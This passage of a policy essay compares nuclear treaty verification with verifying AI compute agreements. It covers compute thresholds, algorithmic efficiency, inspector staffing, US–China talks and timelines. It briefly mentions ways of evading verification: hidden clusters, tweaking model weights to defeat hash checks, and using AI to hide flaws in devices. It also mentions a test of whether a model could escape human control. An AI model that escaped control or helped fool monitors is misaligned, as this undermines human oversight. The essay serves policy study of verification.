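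Fist and colleagues want DARPA, the agency that ran Vela, to have a programme for work that is too expensive for a university and too far from a product for a company. It would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. They describe Vela as a project to verify the test ban of 1963, but it began four years before that treaty. This supports their case for starting early, although Vela's results still came too late for the negotiations.

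Vela also had users who needed its results even without a treaty. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to look for foreign data centres, mainly so that a future agreement would not miss unreported ones. The agencies would probably want that information anyway, so the work would have a permanent user. Equipment that inspectors install in a rival's data centre would have no permanent user. Commercial customers could provide some of the missing demand, since they may want proof that they are getting the model they paid for. However, designers of a product for those customers could assume much more goodwill from the operator than a treaty inspector should.

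University consortia would be slower but comparatively cheap. The first Michigan consortium cost $5 million a year and produced 45 graduates in almost three years. If Milton's count is right, that many new engineers would quadruple the AI verification field. If governments need working equipment within a year or two, a consortium would be a poor first choice, though students could contribute to shared test sites before they graduate.

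Milton proposes that Britain start with its AI Security Institute. The institute could first review Amodo's pilot and try to disguise training as the ordinary running of a model. He says neither step would require it to fund an outside group. It could then set up its own verification team, give grants and host joint experiments with companies and other governments in 2027. Milton estimates that even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

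Milton cites as a precedent the mock weapons inspections that Britain ran at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. The comparison is good because a government can learn a lot about its own objections to inspection before it has a foreign partner. Milton goes too far in calling the Joint Verification Experiment key to the adoption of nuclear verification technology, since the American and Soviet governments had already decided to settle the dispute it addressed.

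### Bringing rivals into the research

China would have little reason to trust equipment that an American agency had designed with American companies. Fist and colleagues also recommend tighter controls on China's access to AI chips, partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Chinese experts might see a verification consortium proposed alongside those controls as another way to preserve an American lead.

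A private organisation can bring American and Chinese researchers together at low cost. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate the most advanced AI. In November the forum published a joint paper by Shih and colleagues, who propose turning broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims and checking them in three complementary ways, through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

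If the parties developed the methods together, they would face the dispute over authentication at the design stage, when changes are easier to make. Britain and Norway did this with their information barrier.

"AI safety in parallel", published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a more modest plan. It argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, but that the United States and China can each make progress separately. They could begin without sharing equipment or having access to each other's data centres. But each country might end up with a system the other distrusts, so they would need to compare designs and test results along the way.

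Panda and McKeon's expert verification exchange would address the divide between AI and nuclear specialists. They think the two groups need to talk more, because AI researchers understand the systems and nuclear specialists know how hard it is to turn a technical method into a diplomatic agreement. They stress the tedious work of settling definitions and procedures, which earlier caused trouble even between American and British weapons experts. McKeon is developing a new project. The exchange could begin without a treaty or expensive hardware.

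The two professions have already had some contact. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened experts to discuss nuclear lessons for AI and the use of AI in nuclear command systems, with background papers by Panda and the nuclear analyst Austin Long. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) describes a week-long trip to the San Francisco area that the Institute for Security and Technology ran for its first group of nuclear policy professionals. Both efforts cover nuclear policy broadly, but an exchange devoted to verification could have nuclear inspectors and chip engineers work on the same mock agreement.

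The field lacks both equipment and coordination. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya calls AI verification "an orphaned problem" because the people who could solve it have not met and agreed on the next steps. Meetings alone would not supply the missing equipment, but an exchange or a small convening body could immediately start bringing these people together and help funders decide which prototypes to pay for.

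A multilateral partnership could later include countries that do not develop leading AI models but would be affected by an agreement. Milton wants Britain to begin discussions on such a partnership and to make verification a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. IPNDV shows that broad membership can spread knowledge, but also that the most important countries may not take part. Starting with a larger group would be risky if it delayed experiments that a few willing participants could run sooner.

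American and Chinese experts would also need some protection from sudden political changes like the one that ended contact between their nuclear laboratories in 1999. AI researchers could reduce that risk by using public models and open designs, and by agreeing before they start which information neither side will share.

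## Differences in what has to be verified

Verification instruments need something to measure, even if American and Chinese engineers design them together, and critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that AI offers enough. Hatz lists their reasons, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, has uses throughout the economy, and develops fast and unpredictably. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that nuclear weapons need extensive infrastructure, while AI can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters.

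The speed of change is the most serious of these problems because it makes most of the others worse. The lack of a physical signature matters less than it first appears.

### Chips emit no radiation

Plutonium emits gamma rays of the same energies wherever it is, and work with nuclear material releases particles that inspectors can collect. Chips emit nothing comparable. An inspector can read a chip's serial number, but the chip itself doesn't show what it computed last week.

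However, radiation is mainly useful for identifying an object that inspectors have already found. Even the helicopters in the Black Sea experiment had to fly within about 70 metres of the warhead to detect it. To find a secret weapons site, governments also need satellite images, intelligence and information from insiders. All of these could also help them find a data centre.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. An Nvidia H100 AI chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six main layers of checks.

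Inspectors would also have a lot to search. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so 100,000 H100s would be 0.5 percent of the total. The five best-funded developers together probably use less than half of that total, so inspectors who watched only those companies would miss most of it.

### Copying a model costs almost nothing

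Nuclear accounting works because stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg less in the store. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can account for the copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with published weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A rule about who may hold a particular model could therefore lose much of its value within a year unless it also applied to developers who publish weights.

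Nuclear secrets were easy to copy too. Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to work by Toby Ord that Hatz summarises. Controls on plutonium were still useful after such leaks, because a state with a stolen design could not build a bomb without the material. A stolen AI model likewise needs chips to run on, but the comparison is weaker here. The thief already has a trained model rather than just a design, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did.

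Inspectors can still monitor the routes by which a model's weights could leave a data centre. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the outside connection carries only 1 megabyte a second, sending them out would take about 23 days, even with no other traffic. But an employee could carry the same file out on a pocket-sized drive, and a radiation detector at the door would not register it.

### The same chips do permitted and forbidden work

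A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors can take a sample and measure how much of the uranium is uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched if that share is at least 20 percent. A chip that has just finished a prohibited computation is physically the same as one that has not, so AI inspectors have to classify the computation rather than the chip.

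The amount of data leaving a group of chips can help separate training from answering users' requests, but some proposals need a much finer distinction. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, while leaving them free to do safety research and serve customers. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and would rather count some harmless work as restricted than miss work that should be restricted. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does toward the limit, but then the company could not use its compute beyond that limit to improve safety.

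Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours, user, model and type of work for each. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 percent with one. They think their basic method would not withstand a company's attempts to evade it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

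For a developer with a million chips, 6 percent is the work of 60,000 chips. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 48 days. Nuclear accounting has a similar weakness at plants that handle material in bulk. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent could lose track of 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

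### Dangerous capability has no agreed unit

The IAEA calls that amount a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

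Critics have disputed these numbers for decades. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council to cut both by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg. The agency has kept its values. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* found the agency's detection goals unchanged about fifteen years after an earlier critique, although the agency no longer applied them everywhere. Whichever side is right, the underlying physics does not change from year to year, so inspectors can plan around it.

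AI researchers have nothing as stable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. The score predicts most test results fairly well, but they acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Several Claude models, for example, did better than their scores predicted on a coding test and worse on an image test, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with the same score could therefore differ in the skill a government is worried about.

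Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

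A limit on loss alone would miss large differences in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Such a limit could also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own risks.

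Direct testing is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

That leaves compute as the best proxy for the capabilities that governments fear, because inspectors can count chips and measure how long they run. But a proxy should have a reasonably steady relationship to what it stands for, and the relationship between compute and capability changes every year.

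### A compute threshold that loses its meaning

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, each a single step of arithmetic, on 100,000 chips. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

Better training methods then reduce the number of operations needed for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimate this from the formula

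*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* is the quality of the training method. They put *k* at 0.168 and find that *b* rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, and Scher and Thiergart used an older estimate of threefold. After one year, the example changes as follows:

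| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 100,000 |
| 3 times | 3.3×10²⁵ | 10 days | 33,000 |
| 6 times | 1.7×10²⁵ | 5 days | 17,000 |
| 50 times | 2×10²⁴ | 14 hours | 2,000 |

If the same sixfold annual gain applied to plutonium, the significant quantity would fall from 8 kg to 1.3 kg after one year and to 37 g after three.

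The range is so wide mainly because *k* is uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate it only from three families of Meta's Llama models, which imply yearly gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times. A single rate may also mislead, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, describes experiments in which switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to having about 6 times as much compute in tiny training runs, but 28 times as much in runs a hundred times larger. A cheat with a small hidden cluster might therefore gain less than the average suggests. But matching a capability that someone else has already shown may be easier than reaching it first. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much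 higher rate for this, though the discussion of it includes reasons to think the figure is too high.

Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 suggests that the problem already exists. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. Outsiders had not known this. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

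Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If methods improve sixfold a year, this tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would also cover more companies, and Sacks objects that the cost would fall hardest on small developers.

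In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an early forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN calls it really bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more compute. He guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3×10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. More capable models would still need more compute.

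How long a compute limit stays useful depends on the agreement's purpose. A limit on the largest training runs may work for some time if governments want to slow the most advanced training, because frontier developers will generally want all the compute they can get. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, a fixed threshold will fail as soon as an ordinary cluster can produce that capability.

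Periodic inspections would also become less effective. Monthly visits, like the IAEA's most frequent ones, might fall during a 29-day training run, but a five-day run could begin and end between visits, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring. Hidden sites would get smaller too. At sixfold progress, 2,000 chips running for three months, near the lower limit of what Baker and colleagues' system covers, could match the original 10²⁶ run after about 19 months. The chips would need less than 1.5 megawatts of power.

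Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or start with a very large share. An agreement could expand monitoring over time by lowering the compute threshold automatically each year or letting a technical body revise it. But a threshold that keeps falling would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities, which would make inspections more expensive and harder to accept.

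Nuclear researchers could run programmes for decades because what they had to detect did not change. A one-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1996 as in 1958, so seismologists could build on every improvement in their instruments. If AI researchers spent even three years perfecting equipment for sites of 100,000 chips, 460 chips might by then be enough to produce the same model in the same 29 days. Long programmes still make sense for problems that do not depend on the size of the training run, such as building tamper-proof enclosures or re-running work without exposing it. Tools that recognise a particular chip's power use, or that work only if forbidden training needs a huge site, have to be ready much sooner.

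### Where AI is easier to check

An inspector who doubts a reading cannot ask a host to dismantle the same warhead again. A recorded AI computation, however, can be re-run, and the result should match the original exactly or nearly so. Inspectors could even apply a better test to last year's records, if the agreement required the operator to keep them.

Cryptography also applies more directly to AI models than to warheads, because a model is itself a digital file, while a nuclear inspector still has to tie a digital record to the object in the container. Both sides can keep a hash of the approved model without exposing its weights, which avoids the custody problem of warhead templates. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but a mismatch does not show that the models behave differently, because an operator could change a single weight and get a completely different hash for a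 model that behaves almost identically.

Even good cryptography can become insecure over time. *AI #197* (Zvi, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the American government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Inspection devices would need a way to receive encryption updates, and the host and inspector would then have to approve each device again.

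Another advantage is that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, so inspectors could register new ones at a small number of factories. The market's rapid growth would also help. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the world's total AI computing power grows at the same rate, a register of new chips would cover 60 percent of it after one year and 84 percent after two. But millions of older chips would remain unregistered, and a secret training run might need only a few thousand of them.

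### Which nuclear methods carry over

| Difference | Nuclear methods that still work | Nuclear methods that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips emit no radiation | Satellite images, intelligence, checks of a building's design | Radiation detectors, environmental samples |
| Models are cheap to copy | Guarding exits, counting the chips that models run on | Inventories of the models themselves |
| The same chips have permitted and forbidden uses | Declarations, continuous monitoring, comparison with a reference | Counting chips without checking their work |
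| Thresholds go out of date | Random sampling, seals, information barriers | Fixed quantities, visits timed in months |

The nuclear verification methods that carry over to AI mostly concern buildings, equipment and records, while those that fail to carry over mostly identify a dangerous substance or track a fixed amount of it. An agreement on how states use large numbers of chips could therefore borrow a good deal from nuclear verification, but an agreement on who may possess a particular model could borrow very little.

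## Differences in the parties, their incentives and the time available

A government that signs a nuclear treaty owns the weapons it promises to limit and employs the people who guard them. Companies own most advanced AI, so a government would have to bind them by law before it could promise a rival that every large training run would be declared. A country that leads in AI may also have less reason to accept limits than a Cold War superpower had. Researchers may have years rather than decades to prepare.

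### Companies own the models and employ the experts

Daley describes how such a promise might work. National law would require AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat. It would receive narrow reports based on those records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for managed access when the evidence suggested a violation.

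Treaty inspectors have worked at private sites before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a Hercules company plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to commercial chemical plants, and *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes that an AI inspectorate involve industry the way the convention's organisation, the OPCW, does. But Hercules was working for the US government, which had signed the treaty. An AI developer competes with other developers for customers, so it would fear its training methods reaching a business rival as well as a foreign military.

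The American government can overrule an AI company. In June 2026 it caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). But switching off a public product is easier than finding out what a company is computing in its own data centres.

Industries can also fight a treaty at home. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries, but never ratified it. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in April 2019 at the annual meeting of the National Rifle Association (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). AI companies could apply similar pressure, although more than 1,200 of the industry's employees asked in July for tools to control the pace of its work.

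Inspections are harder to staff than in the nuclear case. The Americans who measured the Soviet explosion in 1988 could draw on their own country's weapons laboratories and did not work for the party they were checking. Few people outside the AI companies have run a very large training job, so a government that wanted expert inspectors would have to hire them from the companies they would inspect. If it sent them to inspect Chinese developers instead, those developers would see them as engineers from a competitor.

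Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A government could afford to close much of this gap. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a third of what Baker says the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2022. Higher pay would do less to keep inspectors independent. The OPCW makes its staff leave after seven years, and AI inspectors under the same rule would probably return to the industry, so they would have a reason not to offend it.

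AI verification researchers also need a company's permission to work on its largest clusters, whereas the weapons laboratories could test detectors on their own plutonium. Google, for example, could have declined the AVERI pilot. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, looks to the past for a form of oversight that doesn't depend on the industry's permission. A publicly owned test cluster would give verification research some of this independence, because its staff could publish failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

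Governments could also begin by overseeing their own companies. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, recommend that near-term agreements prioritise government oversight of AI laboratories, while states prepare international institutions more slowly. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that rules on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Domestic regulators would need verification tools every year, which would give AI verification researchers a regular user that warhead researchers never had. The tools would still need strengthening before a rival state could rely on them, because a rival, unlike a domestic regulator, cannot assume that the state is not helping the company to cheat.

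### A leader may expect to stay ahead

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. More missiles would not have made either country safe, so they gave up little by agreeing to a limit. A lead in AI may matter much more. If the first country to automate AI research could then improve its systems faster than anyone else, its rivals might never catch up.

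Daley argues that a leader hoping for a lasting lead would stay out of monitoring because it would give rivals warning. Even if neither side expected a lasting lead, he thinks both would want warning only if an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would cost more than secrecy was worth.

American officials often talk as if a lead in AI could be decisive. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he regards an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and thinks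 China's chip industry is probably many years behind. The US government tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in November. Under its five-year plan, China is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

The opposing argument is that both countries would suffer if developers lost control of a powerful system, whoever had built it. Chinese policy has moved towards this view. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 added loss of control to its list of risks in September 2026. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation. Thorbecke adds that China's ruling party has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the control it cares so much about.

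Chinese companies have also recently started to let outsiders test their models. Tencent published independent evaluations of its Hy4 model, and DeepSeek commissioned a test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Thorbecke contrasts this with an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer.

A lead might also not last as long as officials hope. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the training recipe for an American system that automates AI research, and perhaps the weights too. A leading country that believed this would have more reason to accept monitoring, since the advantage it was protecting might last only months.

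Shared danger gives the two governments a stronger reason to talk than to accept inspectors. A government can fear losing control of AI and still decide that the safest course is for its own developers to reach advanced AI first, which is close to Bessent's position. In the Cold War, fear of accidental war led to a direct communications line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, nine years before the first limits on missiles.

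### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The AI talks of 2026 have so far produced something like that communications line. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and describes the summit as having no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz notes that neither side had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

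The Chinese government's account said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, while the American account mostly listed the new arrangements. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements are not arms control because they include no enforcement or verification. She calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

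On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide". Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account had one line on the subject. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation.

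As of early December 2026, neither the September arrangements nor the November statements set a limit that anyone could verify. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are on the agenda.

The dialogue could still be useful to researchers. If the two governments do compare how they test models, their specialists will have an official reason to meet, as seismologists did in the Group of Scientific Experts long before there was a test ban to negotiate. The incident channel may also create some demand for evidence, because a government that receives an alarming report, or a denial, will want to know whether it is true.

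### The inspections that states have accepted

Earlier treaties offer some guide to what the two governments might accept if they ever negotiated limits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In agreements among many states, an international institution inspected in 47 percent of cases, about ten times the share in two-state agreements.

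All ten promises not to interfere with a rival's national technical means (its satellites and other sensors) came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. International institutions, by contrast, used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

Under an agreement between the United States and China alone, each country would therefore probably inspect the other's data centres. Each government would need its own experts and equipment, which would make the staffing problem worse. Other countries also host large numbers of chips, and if they joined, nuclear precedent would favour a permanent institution that relied on remote monitoring.

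*Trust but Quantify*, a second Uppsala analysis by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of checks, how deep inspectors can go, how independent they are, whether inspections happen automatically, the treaty's provisions on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

| Agreement | Parties | Score |
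|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran and six powers | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | Many states | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.8 |

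Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher for verification on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention has hardly any verification even though the weapons it bans are extremely dangerous. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks. They expect verification of frontier AI to be selective and less intrusive.

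States have accepted strong verification without parity. In the Iran deal, one country accepted intrusive inspection in return for relief from sanctions, and IAEA safeguards bind states without nuclear weapons far more tightly than states with them. But in these cases the weaker party accepted inspection, usually for some reward, while Daley's problem is how to persuade the party in the lead to do so. China would also be unlikely to accept the position Iran was in.

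The scores depend partly on weights that the analysts chose. Both studies cover only agreements that states reached, so they can show which inspections accompanied a deal but not whether a different inspection design would have led to agreement where negotiations failed.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, and the record supports this. Under existing treaties, a state can often demand a special inspection only by accusing another state, and governments tend not to do this when the suspect has a powerful ally. With automatic inspections, researchers would have to treat false alarms as a political problem, because diplomats could not hold back an embarrassing inspection of an innocent site.

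### How much time there is

Nuclear verification research mostly moved slowly, but some parts of it were surprisingly quick:

| Nuclear work | Time taken |
|---|---|
| NRDC's first station in Kazakhstan, from agreement to operation | 6 weeks |
| Joint Verification Experiment, from agreement to first explosion | 8 months |
| American and British preparations for the 2011 dismantlement exercise | About 18 months |
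| Vela, from its start to first results from comparing *Ms* with *mb* | About 4 years |
| UK–Norway information barrier, from joint start to plutonium tests | 5 years |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from founding to third trial | 19 years |
| Test ban, from first experts' meeting to treaty | 38 years |

The last figure overstates how long the science took, since much of the delay was political.

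Researchers working on AI verification may not have even four years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By the group's definition, a company would then rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

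Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold.

The group's forecasts have changed considerably within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. At that pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Three months later, METR's estimate implied a speed-up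 that had less than a 4 percent chance under even the update's most aggressive model.

*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) is more sceptical. It predicts that AI will be able to do knowledge work and software engineering between 2031 and 2034, and will have effects on the scale of an economic revolution between 2038 and 2048. It puts the chance of a fast takeoff by 2027 at about 12 percent. This forecast deserves less weight on the near term because it dates from February, before METR's estimate, and appears on an individual's website. But forecasts that changed this much in three months could change back, so a funder would be unwise to plan for only one date.

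If the AI Futures Project is right, researchers have about a year, which is enough time for only the first two items in the table. Harack and colleagues estimate that verifying data-centre computation would require five years of serious effort, which would be far too long. If the sceptical forecast is right, a five-year programme that began now would finish near the start of the critical period.

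Money can speed up the work that small teams do in parallel. Many prototypes have yet to be built, and several red teams could attack the same device at once. Building joint confidence is much harder to speed up because the steps must happen in order. Engineers on each side have to examine a device, object to parts of it and then examine the revised version. In the Trilateral Initiative, the states might have needed 18 months to review one measuring system. The British and Americans negotiated well in their 2006 exercise partly because they had quarrelled during the one in 2002. Governments could shorten the gap between such exercises, but new partners would still need a first exercise in which to make mistakes.

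The slow work should therefore start before the equipment is ready. American and Chinese engineers could practise approving a simple device while others build the real system. Even a finished system would need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that chemical inspectors still largely follow protocols from 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

AI could also do some of the research. If verification researchers gained the same 1.7-fold speed-up as Anthropic, five years of work would take about three. They may gain less, because they lack a leading developer's computing power and unreleased models, and some of their work involves making and testing hardware. The same speed-up would also mean that the AI systems they are preparing to verify arrive sooner.

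AI may be most useful for authentication. If the design of a device is public, each side could have its own models search it for hidden flaws, so neither would have to trust the other's assurances. But a state could also use AI to hide flaws better. A government whose secrets depended on the device would probably still want its own engineers to take one apart.
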